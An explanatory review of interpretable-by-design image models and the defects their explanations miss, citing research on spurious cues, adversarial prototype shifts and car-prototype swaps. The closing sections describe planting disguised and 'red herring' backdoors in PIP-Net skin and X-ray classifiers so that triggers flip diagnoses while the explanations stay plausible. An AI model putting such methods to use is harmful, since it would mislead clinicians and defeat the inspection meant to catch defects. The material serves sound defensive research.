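# Defects that stay hidden in interpretable-by-design models

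## What do interpretable-by-design models show, and what do they leave unseen?

An interpretable-by-design model is a machine-learning model whose architecture forces every decision through parts meant for people to read: named concepts, stored example patches, or a small number of active components. The model's explanation is what it displays through these parts. A dense model is an ordinary neural network with no such parts built in. Millions of learned numbers, called weights, jointly produce its answer, and hardly any of them stands for something a person could name. Explaining why a dense model gave a certain answer therefore requires post hoc analysis, which is any examination of a trained model that goes beyond reading a built-in explanation.

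Under the causal test in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026), a design counts as interpretable if its readable parts lie on the path of the computation, so that changing them changes the output. An explanation that a second system writes after the answer fails this test, however convincing it sounds.

### Three families

A concept bottleneck model first predicts named concepts, then predicts the label from those concepts alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave the idea its current form and applied it to grading knee arthritis from X-rays. Radiologists had assessed the images on ten clinical variables, including joint space narrowing, bone spurs and calcification. One network, the encoder g, turns the image x into ten concept values. A much smaller function, the head f, turns those values into a severity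 grade, so the prediction is f(g(x)). People can also intervene on the concepts. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact can correct that one value, and the head recomputes the grade.

A prototype network classifies an input by its resemblance to stored examples. The best-known one is ProtoPNet, which Chen, Li and colleagues introduced in *This Looks Like That* (2018) and applied to naming the bird in a photograph. A convolutional network (the usual kind for images) turns the picture into a 7 by 7 grid of cells, each described by a list of a few hundred numbers. The model also stores ten prototypes per species, each a list of the same kind copied from a patch of a training photograph. For every prototype, the model finds the closest cell in the new picture and converts the squared distance d² into a similarity score, log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)), where ε is a small constant.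 The score is high when the distance is near zero and falls towards zero as the distance grows. The encoder does all of this, and the model's head then multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the products for each species. For a picture of a red-bellied woodpecker, the explanation pairs the bird's head with a stored head (similarity 6.499) and its wing with a stored wing (4.392).

In a sparse model, each decision uses only a few weights, units or parts of the input. In *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021) made the last layer of an image classifier sparse and left its encoder dense. The encoder produces 2,048 features, which the last layer weighs for each class. They refitted that layer under a penalty that drives most weights to zero, until 20 to 30 features per class remained. For the class "quill", these features seem to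 include one for feather-like texture and one for a glass bottle in the background.

A newer approach makes the whole network sparse. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models on Python code, with only about one weight in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest models. They could then draw the full circuit that decides whether a string should close with a single or double quotation mark, which has twelve nodes and nine connections. Such a model has no clean division into encoder and head. People read the circuit for one task, after a pruning procedure has removed everything the task does not need.

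### What a reader can check by hand

Take a cut-down knee model with three concepts, a linear head and made-up numbers. A total above 2 means "severe".

| Concept | Value from the encoder | Weight in the head | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint space narrowing | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.80 |
| Bone spurs | 0.7 | 1.5 | 1.05 |
| Calcification | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| Total | | | 2.95 |

A reader can redo this sum in a minute and work out that without the bone spurs the total would be 1.90 and the prediction would flip. She would also notice immediately if the head gave calcification an absurd weight of 20.

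The 0.7 is harder to trace. In the actual knee model of Koh and colleagues, each concept value comes from a pretrained ResNet-18 that they fine-tuned. This 18-layer convolutional network has roughly eleven million weights, too many for anyone to follow the computation by hand. We know only that training rewarded the network for matching the radiologists' labels in the "bone spurs" slot. ProtoPNet's similarity scores are also hard to trace, because they depend on convolutional layers taken from standard image classifiers.

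Real heads are also harder to read than the table. The bird version of the concept bottleneck model has 112 attributes and 200 species, so its linear head has 22,400 weights. The knee version uses a small three-layer network as its head, so a concept no longer has one fixed weight that a reader could look up.

### The case for transparent designs

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, is the best-known advocate of these designs. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argued that interpretable models "provide their own explanations, which are faithful to what the model actually computes." She wrote that if people replaced every dense model with an equally accurate interpretable one, "we would identify flaws in our models and data".

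One of Rudin's reasons was that a separate explanation of a dense model cannot match it everywhere, because an explanation that did would be the model itself, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases, and the user cannot tell which ones. Adding an explanation also leaves people with two models to debug. She reported that, in a project on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, interpreting the results and reprocessing the data improved accuracy far more than the choice of algorithm did, and revealed errors in the data.

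Rudin's most concrete example is a network for chest X-rays. Its developers noticed that it was picking up on the word "portable" in the image, which refers to the type of X-ray machine, not the state of the patient's lungs. She writes that the problem "would never have gone unnoticed" if they had used an interpretable model or even a post hoc explanation.

Chen and colleagues, with Rudin among them, made the same case for ProtoPNet, which they credited with a "transparent reasoning process" and explanations that "are actually used during classification and are not created posthoc." Later papers take an equally strong position. Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, write that "Users can easily identify flaws in ProtoPNets" and treat repair as the remaining difficulty. Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025), in *Models That Are Interpretable But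 Not Transparent*, again say that inherently interpretable models naturally provide faithful explanations.

Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, discuss a mammogram classifier that has stored a patch of text, perhaps a doctor's note or a patient ID, as one of its prototypes. A doctor who looks through the prototypes sees writing where there should be tissue. The open problem, they say, is how to replace the bad prototype with a better one without retraining the model. They also add a caution that later summaries tend to omit. They often prefer fully interpretable models, whose whole calculation a person can follow, to partially interpretable ones, and they hold that an interpretable model only allows people to decide whether to trust it.

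In this case, the explanation is faithful to the head's computation by construction, because the sum in the table is the decision. But readers can count on seeing flaws only if each value entering the head means what they think it means.

Rudin's argument is strongest when a model's inputs are individually interpretable. Lipton (2016) had already identified this in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* as a condition for reading a model part by part. One of Rudin's examples is a scoring system for the risk of arrest within three years of release from prison. Someone released at 22 with two prior arrests, neither of them for a local ordinance, gets one point for age and one for the arrests, and two points correspond to a risk of 73.1%. Age and arrests are entries on a form, so the system needs no encoder to process them. In an image model, the head's inputs are the encoder's outputs, and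 it is far from obvious that Rudin's argument still applies.

### Three defects, and what makes one hidden

A spurious cue, such as the word "portable", is a feature that correlates with the label in the training data but is not a valid reason for it. Lipton recounts a subtler case, a model that rated pneumonia patients as less likely to die if they also had asthma. The patients with asthma did die less often in the data, because they had received more aggressive treatment. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have given them lower priority.

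A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when a chosen signal, the trigger, is present. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) described the threat to people who outsource training or start from someone else's pretrained network. In its example, a street sign classifier works normally except that it reports a speed limit when a stop sign carries a particular sticker. Clean accuracy is a model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger, and attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the prediction changes as the attacker intended. Interpretable-by-design image models are as exposed to this threat as dense ones, since their encoders usually start out as pretrained networks.

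A misleading explanation leads a competent reader to a false belief about what in the input decided the case. The arithmetic behind it can still be correct. For example, a prototype network may report a high similarity between two patches that both look like a bird's head to a person, when it matched them on something else, such as the lighting. Misleading explanations can arise by accident, but Baniecki and Biecek (2025) built them on purpose in *Birds look like cars*.

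These categories overlap. A backdoor is much like a spurious cue that somebody made and kept out of ordinary data, and a misleading explanation can hide either. The difference between a cue and a backdoor matters mostly for testing. If the test images come from the same source as the training images, they also contain the natural cue, which makes the model look better than it is. A backdoor's trigger is absent from the test images, so it has no effect on the score.

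A defect is hidden when clean accuracy looks normal and the explanation does not reveal the flaw. The quill classifier's reliance on glass bottles is not hidden, because anyone who reads the sparse head can see that a bottle counts as evidence for a quill and can ask whether it should. Likewise, a backdoored prototype network that displayed the trigger sticker as its best-matching patch would have a serious defect, but not a hidden one. "Hidden" here means hidden from someone reading the explanation, and post hoc analysis may still find such a defect.

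Measuring concept accuracy gives only limited extra protection against hidden defects. Koh and colleagues use it to judge whether predicted concepts match the true ones, but they note that a model that learned spurious correlations can also score well on concepts if the validation set is skewed.

### Where a defect can sit

The encoder is the most obvious place for a hidden defect. Suppose one clinic sees mostly severe knee cases, and its machine prints a small mark in the corner of every X-ray. After training, the encoder may raise the bone-spur value whenever the mark is present. The head receives 0.7, correctly multiplies it by 1.5 and adds the result to the total, and the reader sees "bone spurs: 0.7" with no sign of the mark. In a prototype network, the equivalent flaw is in the distances, because the encoder alone determines which patches count as close.

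A defect can also be carried in the concept values passed to the head, when a value contains more information than its label describes. This is called leakage. Koh and colleagues describe a joint training scheme that minimises the label error plus λ times the concept error. When λ is small, the encoder can shift the concept values in whatever way helps predict the label. It might then give spurs a value of 0.70 in one group of patients and 0.74 in another. A person would read both as "probably a spur", but the head can use the difference. Rudin and colleagues make the related point that a network can classify every concept correctly without routing all information about each concept through that concept's own slot. Some newer designs add a second route deliberately. The 2026 survey by Gao and colleagues describes hybrid models in which the head receives both the concepts and a set of unnamed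 values. This side channel recovers accuracy, but the explanation then matches the computation less closely.

The last place a defect can hide is the head itself, if it is too large to read. An image classifier with 2,048 features and 1,000 classes has about two million weights in its last layer. Every weight is open to inspection, and the layer is only a weighted sum, but Lipton pointed out that a linear model with enough dimensions can be less transparent than a compact neural network. People tend to look at the largest contributions. If ten features contribute 1 point each and two thousand others contribute 0.01 each, the top ten account for 10 points out of 30, and a reader who inspects only those would miss a defect spread thinly over the rest. Wong and colleagues address this problem with sparse heads, which keep only 20 or 30 features. Those features come without names, though, so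 Wong and colleagues had to use post hoc tools to find out what each one responds to.

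## Can a prototype network decide by something its prototypes do not show?

A prototype network pairs each feature with a patch of a training photograph, so it seems to need no post hoc tools to show what its features respond to. Whether the patch explains a high score depends on how the network computes the match.

### From patch to score

ProtoPNet scores the match between a cell of the photograph and a stored prototype as

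log((d + 1)/(d + ε)),

where d here stands for the squared distance between their two lists of numbers (128 each in the smallest version).

With ε = 0.0001, a cell at d = 0.01 scores log(1.01/0.0101), which is about 4.6, and a cell at d = 0.5 scores log(1.5/0.5001), about 1.1. A perfect copy of the prototype would score about 9.2, the maximum. If Chen and colleagues used the same ε, the woodpecker's head in their example, which scored 6.499, lay at a squared distance of about 0.0014 from the stored head. Because d adds up the differences across all 128 numbers, it doesn't show whether one number differs a lot or all of them differ a little. Since none of the numbers has a name, a reader could not do much with the breakdown anyway.

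Chen and colleagues train the network in three stages. They first adjust the encoder and the prototypes together, with the head's weights frozen at 1 between a prototype and its own species and −0.5 between a prototype and every other species. Besides the usual penalty for wrong answers, one penalty pulls some patch of every training photograph towards a prototype of the right species, and another pushes its patches away from the prototypes of other species. They then replace each prototype with the nearest patch list from the training photographs of its species, a step called projection. Finally, they refit the head and shrink the negative weights towards zero.

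Before projection, a prototype is a point in feature space that need not correspond to any photograph. Projection replaces it with the exact list of numbers that the encoder computed for part of a real photograph, such as the head of one particular woodpecker, and that part becomes the prototype's picture. Chen and colleagues also proved that, under certain assumptions, projection leaves confident correct predictions unchanged if it moves the prototypes only a little. But the exact match and the proof both concern the numbers, not what a person can see in the picture. The two extra penalties favour any feature that sorts photographs by species, whether or not a person would notice it, and projection then attaches a recognisable picture to that feature.

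The outline of the picture is approximate too. The software enlarges the 7 by 7 map of scores to the size of the photograph and draws the smallest rectangle that contains the top 5% of values. The rectangle marks the position of the matching cell, but the cell's values can depend on pixels well outside the rectangle, because each layer of a convolutional network uses a wider area of the photograph than the one before.

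Chen and colleagues found that the patches nearest to each prototype generally showed the same thing, such as the heads of black-footed albatrosses or the yellow wing stripes of golden-winged warblers. The exceptions were usually background patches, which they could prune automatically. But a later evaluation, *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025), found that ProtoPNet had mostly learned low-level image characteristics instead of the intended object parts, and that pruning could not consistently remove the background prototypes.

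### A cue in every patch

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, argued that ProtoPNet's explanations make sense only if two patches look similar to the network exactly when they look similar to a person. If the network and the person find the patches similar for different reasons, the person would have to interpret the encoder's numbers, which nobody can do. They designed two experiments, one for each direction of this condition.

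For the first, they picked 100 of the 200 bird species at random and saved the training photographs of those species as JPEG files at 20% quality. JPEG saves space by discarding detail, and the damage at this setting is barely visible to a person. They left the photographs of the other 100 species unchanged. A split like this could easily arise by accident when a team collects training data from two sources. Hoffmann and colleagues trained one ProtoPNet with each of three encoders, and later tried a remedy in which every training image of every species had a 50% chance of compression. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

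| Encoder | Ordinary training, original test photos | Half the species compressed, test photos compressed to match | Half the species compressed, original test photos | Random compression for all species, original test photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 75.75 | 80.19 | 44.75 | 76.32 |
| ResNet-34 | 79.58 | 82.14 | 46.12 | 77.70 |
| VGG-19 | 76.39 | 81.08 | 49.60 | 76.30 |

The networks trained on the split data reached 80 to 82% accuracy when the test photographs were compressed in the same way, and 45 to 50% on the original test set. The photographs of the 100 untouched species are identical in both test sets, so the whole loss came from the other 100 species, whose accuracy must have dropped by roughly 63 to 72 points.

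On matching test photographs, all three networks were also 2.6 to 4.7 points more accurate than their ordinarily trained counterparts, presumably because detecting compression narrows the 200 candidates to 100. Checking accuracy on test photographs from the same two sources would therefore not have revealed the problem.

The explanations stayed plausible throughout. For a compressed test photograph, the network matched a patch of the bird to a similar-looking prototype with a high score, much as a person would. When Hoffmann and colleagues fed in the original photograph, the score for that prototype dropped sharply, although the two versions look alike. The top-ranked prototypes for one version were often no longer at the top for the other.

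Nothing on display pointed to compression, and it is hard to see how anything could have. When a network relies on the word "portable" in an X-ray, a rectangle can mark the word, but compression affects the whole image. It is present in the bird's head, the wing, the background and the stored patches, so a network can match head to head, in the right place, while relying heavily on compression.

With the random-compression remedy, two of the three networks came within 0.6 points of their accuracy under ordinary training on the original test photographs, and ResNet-34 lost 1.9 points. On compressed test photographs, accuracy fell to between 74.6 and 76.6%, so the networks lost the advantage that the cue had given them. The similarity scores became much steadier, but Hoffmann and colleagues say that the problem did not disappear completely. The remedy also depends on knowing that compression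 is the problem, and they knew this because they had introduced it themselves.

### A head on a stomach

The second experiment tested whether a prototype could match an image patch that looks nothing like it to a person. Hoffmann and colleagues took a correctly classified photograph in which a "head" prototype matched the bird's head. They then looked for a slight change to the pixels that would lower the prototype's score at the head and raise it at the stomach. They limited the change to 8 steps on a scale of 255 for each pixel value, which is too small for people to notice. After the change, the head prototype matched the stomach best, and the network still predicted the correct species.

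The method was tested on 200 correctly classified test photographs, with the five best-matching prototypes for each. An attempt counted as a success if the added noise could move the best match for any of the five to another patch. It succeeded for 99.5% of photographs with the ResNet-18 encoder and 93.0% with ResNet-34. Adversarial training, which adds similar noise to the images while the network learns, cut these rates to 34% and 27%. It also cut accuracy on undisturbed photographs from 75.8% to 56.3% and from 79.6% to 58.8%, a relative drop of about a quarter for each network.

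This result is less worrying for everyday use than the JPEG one, because someone with access to the network's weights has to compute the noise. Dense image models are vulnerable to the same sort of manipulation, and Hoffmann and colleagues call the finding not overly surprising. But it shows that the displayed match is as fragile as the underlying encoder, even when the prediction stays the same.

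Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash had already traced the weakness to the encoder in *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models* (2019). They worked with a predecessor of ProtoPNet that compares whole images of handwritten digits with 15 stored prototypes. One image of a 2 was closest to a prototype of a 2, at a distance of 0.23. After a small change to the image, the closest prototype was a 0, at a distance of 0.94, but the network still labelled the image a 2. The designers of such models had made sure the weights in the head were stable, but nobody had required the same of the step that computes the distances.

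### Birds that look like cars

The noise experiment altered only the photographs, whereas Baniecki and Biecek altered the prototypes. They used ProtoViT, a more recent prototype network whose encoder is a vision transformer, an image model that processes a picture as a sequence of patches. ProtoViT measures similarity by the angle between lists instead of the distance, with a maximum score of 4 in their setup. It still uses projection to give each prototype its picture.

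They trained ProtoViT on the 200 bird species in the usual way. Then they replaced each prototype with whichever patch from the car photographs the encoder placed closest to it, and trained the network a little further. As a cruder baseline, they ran the ordinary projection step during training with car photographs instead of bird photographs.

| Encoder | Bird prototypes | Car prototypes, crude projection | Car prototypes, closest patches |
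|---|---|---|---|
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2 | 74.5 | 85.7 |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1 | 77.1 | 83.6 |
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5 | 68.6 | 77.8 |

With the best encoder, a bird classifier with car prototypes was 1.5 points less accurate than one with bird prototypes. With the smallest encoder, the gap was 6.7 points. Baniecki and Biecek also tested prototypes made from photographs of 13 bird species that are not in the dataset, and with the best encoder the classifier was no more accurate with these than with the cars (85.6%).

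Some of the resulting explanations are almost reasonable, such as one prototype that paired black wings with black car doors and another that paired orange plumage with orange paintwork. Others are absurd. The strongest evidence that one bird was a least auklet, a small seabird, was that its eye resembled a car headlight, with a similarity score of 3.23 out of 4.

This most likely works because the network uses its prototypes as reference points, much as a surveyor can fix a position from its distances to a few landmarks that have nothing in common with the place. If the encoder has already put the species in different regions of feature space, the head can learn which combination of similarities goes with which species, and many sets of reference points will do. The drop with the smallest encoder fits this account, since a weaker encoder presumably separates the species less well, so more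 depends on the prototypes. The crude baseline fits it too, and shows that the choice of reference points still matters.

A network with car prototypes would not fool anyone who saw the full photographs. Baniecki and Biecek claim only that the manipulation may be hard to spot when people see small patches, especially as people tend to accept matches they expect to find. The experiment also required full control over the model. It is useful as proof that a prototype network can be accurate while the reasons it displays are nonsense, so good accuracy is not evidence that the prototypes mean what they seem to mean.

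### Explainable but uninterpretable?

Baniecki and Biecek conclude that prototype networks are "at most explainable, but uninterpretable". They consider prototypes useful for visualising and questioning a network, as post hoc tools are for any dense model, but see no reason to trust prototype networks more than dense ones in high-stakes decisions.

The verdict is wrong by the causal test in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, because the similarity scores are part of the computation, even in the car model, and changing one changes the total. A reader can find out exactly which prototypes pushed the prediction towards one species, which is more than a dense model offers. But "this prototype contributed 6.5 points" is a much weaker statement than "the network recognised the woodpecker's head", and Chen and colleagues promoted the architecture on the stronger claim,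 saying that it reasons in a way qualitatively similar to an ornithologist. The JPEG networks did not reason that way, and their explanations did not show this.

The evidence for the verdict also comes mostly from networks that somebody tampered with. It shows that the architecture cannot guarantee meaningful matches, but not that a given untampered network lacks them. Baniecki and Biecek allow that individual networks may differ in this respect. The 2025 evaluation that found low-level characteristics in ordinary ProtoPNets is more relevant to untampered networks, and it tends to support their verdict.

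Even if every match were meaningful, ProtoPNet displays only the best ones, and these might not be enough to settle the prediction. In *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025) give the example of a network with five prototypes that separates emperor penguins from royal penguins. On one photograph the scores are 1, 3, 1, 8 and 2, where the 8 is for a royal penguin's beak. The head turns these into 47 points for emperor and 115 for royal, and an explanation limited to one match would show the royal beak with its score of 8. On a second photograph the first two scores, for an emperor's beak and neck patch, are 6 and 7, and the rest are the same. Emperor now has 137 points and royal still has 115, so the prediction changes to emperor, but the one-match explanation stays the same.

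Soria and colleagues then counted how many top matches a trained ProtoPNet would have to display before the prediction could no longer change, whatever the hidden scores were. On the bird photographs the average was 239, out of an initial 2,000 prototypes, with 217 when the network was right and 352 when it was wrong. On all seven of their datasets except handwritten digits, the ten best matches were usually not enough to guarantee the prediction.

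This test is strict because it allows for any combination of hidden scores below the lowest displayed score, including combinations that no photograph of a bird would produce. The number needed in practice is probably lower. Still, 239 is far more than ten, and a reader who sees ten plausible matches cannot tell whether the other scores would have overturned the decision.

### Explaining what a prototype matches

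One reply is to keep the architecture and add information about each match. Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020) did this before the JPEG experiment, in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*. They slightly altered a photograph's hue, saturation, contrast, shape or texture, passed it through a trained ProtoPNet again, and measured how much the similarity score fell at the same location. A large fall means that the altered characteristic matters for that match. To describe a prototype in general, they averaged the falls over all training photographs, giving more weight to those where the prototype was clearly present.

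Some results contradict what a person would guess from the picture. Hue mattered most for one prototype that showed webbed feet, though a reader would naturally take it to be about their shape. Its closest matches from other species were birds with red feet. Another prototype showed a red eye but also matched black-eyed birds, because it responded to the light and dark stripes around the eye.

The evidence that these measurements carry over from training to test photographs is weak, though. Nauta and colleagues read very small p-values from a test for differences as confirmation that there is no difference, when small p-values normally indicate that there is one. The method also covers only the five characteristics it varies, and compression is not among them. The texture measurement, which smooths away fine detail, might have reacted to compression, but a reader would then have seen "texture"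 and probably thought of feathers. The method is also a post hoc analysis, applied to a model that was presented as not needing one.

### Networks without projection

The car experiment exploited the projection step, so it would not work on a network without that step, as Baniecki and Biecek acknowledge. PIP-Net (2023) is the main example of such a network. It has no stored lists. Instead, each of the encoder's output channels is itself a prototype, and the channels' scores at each location add up to 1. The head's weights are never negative, and most are zero. PIP-Net also has a pre-training stage meant to bring the encoder's measure of similarity closer to human judgment. The encoder receives two altered copies of the same image, and training rewards it for assigning corresponding patches to the same prototype.

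The sparse head shortens the explanations. *Beyond L2* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, 2026) repeated the earlier count across several designs on the same bird dataset. ProtoPNet needed 314 prototypes on average to guarantee a prediction, and PIP-Net needed 18. ProtoPool, which shares prototypes between species, needed 67, and TesNet, which compares angles, needed 58. PIP-Net's count varied widely (the standard deviation was 38), and its advantage varies with the data. Even by the method in the paper that gave the lowest counts, PIP-Net needed about 103 prototypes on a flower dataset and 30 on one of cats and dogs.

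In return, PIP-Net gives up the link between prototypes and training patches that projection provided. ProtoPNet uses the stored patch in its calculation, whereas PIP-Net's reader sees the training patches on which a channel scored highest, selected after training, and has to guess what they have in common. PIP-Net is also vulnerable to other attacks, even without projection. Baniecki and Biecek also planted backdoors in it that its explanations did not reveal. The pre-training should help with any change included in the altered copies, but if compression is not among them, there is no obvious reason why the encoder would learn to ignore it.

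### Tying prototypes to object parts

Much of the recent work tries to make each prototype represent one recognisable part of the object. Without constraints, prototypes tend to become redundant. Nauta and colleagues found 63 pairs of identical prototypes within species in a single ProtoPNet. According to *This Looks Distinctly Like That* (2026), unconstrained prototypes converge on the single most informative region of the image, and extra training penalties are not enough to prevent this. In *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning*, Zhu, Fan and colleagues (2025) cluster features from large general-purpose vision models into distinct parts for each class, rather than learning prototypes by trial and error. They score the explanations on how distinct the parts are and how much of the object they cover.

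Other designs use outlines of image regions, called segmentation masks. *LucidPPN* (2024) uses masks from a separate part-finding network to align its prototypes with parts such as the head or the belly. It also splits the encoder into two branches, one that handles shape and texture from a greyscale image and one that handles colour, so the webbed-feet confusion should be visible in the explanation. *ProtoMask* (2025) uses masks to tie each prototype to a defined region of the image. In its comparison with older designs, ProtoPNet's visualisation spread over the image without a clear subject, whereas prototypes in PIP-Net and ProtoPool corresponded to a single attribute, such as the pattern of the feathers or the grass in the background. The grass prototype worked as an explanation should, because a reader who saw it could object that grass is a poor reason to name a bird.

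*OPAL* (Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, 2026), the most recent of these designs, uses neither projection nor masks. It gives each class a set of slots that stay fixed during training. The slots compete at every location, so one location cannot fully support two of them, and each slot takes its score from a single location. Carretero and colleagues report better accuracy than ordinary classifiers built on the same encoders. They describe the patch at the chosen location as the exact evidence behind the slot's contribution. That is true of the cell in the encoder's output, but less clearly true of the pixels in the patch, for the same reason that ProtoPNet's rectangles are approximate.

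These designs mostly improve how well a network shows where it found its evidence. The JPEG networks would have done well by that standard, since matching one compressed head to another is correct by location. The colour branch in *LucidPPN* gofurther by separating colour from other content, but compression artefacts would probably end up in the other branch, together with the texture of the feathers. Repeating the JPEG experiment on these newer networks would take little work and would directly test whether aligning prototypes with parts also brings the network's measure of similarity closer to a person's.

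## Can a backdoor be planted without appearing in the explanation?

PIP-Net's encoder is an ordinary image network, so whoever trains it can teach it to react to a secret signal, even though PIP-Net has no stored patches that somebody could exchange for car parts. In an interpretable-by-design model, the signal has to pass through the readable part to reach the answer, because the head receives nothing else, whereas in a dense model it can take any route through the weights. An attacker who wants to stay unnoticed therefore has to control both the prediction and what people see in the readable part.

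Baniecki and Biecek hid a backdoor in a prototype network by keeping the displayed patches away from the trigger. Lai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Deception in Explainable AI*, planted one in concept bottleneck models. Their trigger is a particular combination of concept values, so the explanation always shows it, but it looks much like any other list of concepts.

### What a hidden trigger has to change

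PIP-Net's head is simple enough that we can work out what a hidden trigger must do. Each prototype gets a presence score between 0 and 1, which is the highest score its channel reaches anywhere in the image. The head then adds up the weighted presence scores for each class.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a photograph of a harmless mole contains one patch that counts towards "benign" (presence 0.9, weight 4) and one that counts towards "malignant" (presence 0.5, weight 6). The totals are 3.6 and 3.0, so the network predicts benign. If a small sticker in the corner raises the malignant presence score to 0.7, the malignant total becomes 4.2 and the prediction changes to malignant. The display still consists of the same two rectangles in the same places. A sticker in the corner can affect the score because, as in ProtoPNet, a cell's values can depend on pixels well outside its rectangle.

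The same scores always give the same totals, so a trigger that changes the answer has to change at least one score. Dense models have no such constraint. *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) described attacks on dense models explained with post hoc tools. The tools highlighted the trigger of a plain backdoor as strong evidence for the false class. In a "full-disguise" version, the trigger changed the prediction but not the explanation. This can happen because a post hoc tool computes its explanation separately from the answer.

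PIP-Net's design therefore helps, because the attack must leave a trace in numbers that anyone can print out. But the trace may be a shift from 0.5 to 0.7, and a doctor who receives one photograph has no sticker-free copy to compare it with.

### Skin lesions and bone X-rays

Baniecki and Biecek trained PIP-Net to sort skin lesions into benign and malignant and bone X-rays into normal and abnormal. They assumed an attacker with full access to the model and the data, such as a contractor who trains the network and delivers it. The trigger was a small patch in a corner of the image, and it had to reverse the network's answer. To make the task harder, they used four different patches and put them in corners chosen at random.

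A naive backdoor of this kind is visible in the explanation, because one of the prototypes lands on the patch and a person can see a rectangle around something that is not part of the lesion. Baniecki and Biecek therefore built two versions that hide the backdoor. The disguised version keeps the explanation of a triggered image close to what it would have been without the trigger. The "red herring" version changes the explanation along with the answer, so that it offers strong false evidence for the new answer.

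Hiding the trigger is hard in PIP-Net because the network shows evidence for every class. Even if the evidence for "malignant" looks clean, a doctor might also check the evidence for "benign", which could point to the trigger. Baniecki and Biecek therefore had to make the explanations for both classes look right.

The table gives clean accuracy before and after the attack and the attack success rate, all in per cent and averaged over three runs.

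| Images | Encoder | Disguised: accuracy | Disguised: success | Red herring: accuracy | Red herring: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin | ResNet-18 | 86.3 → 84.3 | 87.8 | 86.3 → 85.8 | 89.1 |
| Skin | ResNet-50 | 87.3 → 82.5 | 81.6 | 87.0 → 85.8 | 90.5 |
| Skin | ConvNeXt-T | 87.6 → 87.5 | 91.0 | 87.6 → 87.6 | 97.3 |
| Bone | ResNet-18 | 81.2 → 76.7 | 77.1 | 81.2 → 74.8 | 77.9 |
| Bone | ResNet-50 | 82.2 → 76.9 | 74.6 | 82.2 → 79.5 | 84.5 |
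| Bone | ConvNeXt-T | 82.6 → 80.2 | 83.6 | 82.6 → 82.2 | 95.8 |

With the ConvNeXt encoder, the most modern of the three, the disguised backdoor lowered accuracy on skin lesions by a tenth of a percentage point and flipped the prediction on 91% of triggered images. The X-rays were harder, and the ResNet encoders lost between 2 and 5.3 points under the disguise. Baniecki and Biecek attribute this to X-rays and ResNets giving worse results in ordinary training too. A hospital that receives the finished network doesn't see its accuracy before the attack, so it could easily take 76.9% for the best such a network can do on bone X-rays.

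The red herring had a higher success rate than the disguise in all six rows and reduced accuracy less in five of them. One would expect this from how the head computes the total, since the disguise has to flip the total while changing the scores as little as possible, whereas the red herring can change them by any amount.

Baniecki and Biecek also measured how far the backdoored network's explanations drifted from those of the original network. Under the disguise, the drift was on average only 1.3 times as large for triggered images as for ordinary ones. Under the red herring, it was 26 times as large. The red herring also disturbed the explanations of ordinary images, which drifted 1.5 to 13 times as far as under the disguise with the same encoder and images. Someone who had kept the original network could notice this, but a victim would rarely have that network.

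The example explanations differ in how much they reveal. In one X-ray, the prediction changed from abnormal to normal, and a single patch that did not contain the trigger accounted for most of the evidence. In another case, the only visible change was one additional prototype, which looked plausible. The one clue in a disguised explanation is that the evidence may fit the other label better, but this would help only in a clear-cut case.

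### Where the disguise failed

The explanation did expose the trigger in some cases. Baniecki and Biecek show triggered images where the prediction stayed the same, where a prototype highlighted the patch, and where both happened. They found these failures only with one particular corner or one particular patch out of the four.

The paper does not report how often the explanation pointed to the patch. Its 91% success rate counts every changed prediction, whether or not the explanation did so, and is therefore an upper limit on how often the attack both worked and stayed hidden. The only evidence that the trigger stays hidden is the drift measurements and the example images. However, an actual attacker would have no reason to use all four corners and all four patches, and could keep only the combinations that worked.

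PIP-Net was also supposed to have a safeguard against strange inputs. Nauta (2023) wrote in *PIP-Net* that the network would abstain when it found no relevant prototypes in an image, which would show people that the input was unfamiliar. Baniecki and Biecek could not reproduce this in their medical networks. When given photographs of birds, the networks treated about 65% of them as ordinary medical images and never abstained. Such networks are unlikely to abstain because of a small patch in the corner of an image.

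### Why a review of all the prototypes finds nothing

A buyer could go through all the prototypes before using the network, instead of checking explanations one at a time. The skin lesion network uses 70 prototypes, so looking at the ten closest patches for each would mean viewing 700 small pictures. She would then find any prototype that showed ink marks or text.

Someone inspecting the image patches that illustrate each channel would not find the backdoor if none of the source images contains the trigger. Suppose one channel responds to the ragged edge of a lesion and also to lesions in images with the trigger. Without such images in the collection, the channel's ten example patches all show ragged edges. Looking at a hundred patches per channel would not reveal the backdoor either.

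Baniecki and Biecek point out that medical images already contain spurious cues, accidental features that correlate with the diagnosis and can act as natural triggers. Because these cues are in the collection, a review of the prototypes might reveal them. The review could reveal a planted trigger only if the buyer happened to draw the prototype pictures from the attacker's poisoned images, and even then the disguise is meant to keep prototypes off the patch.

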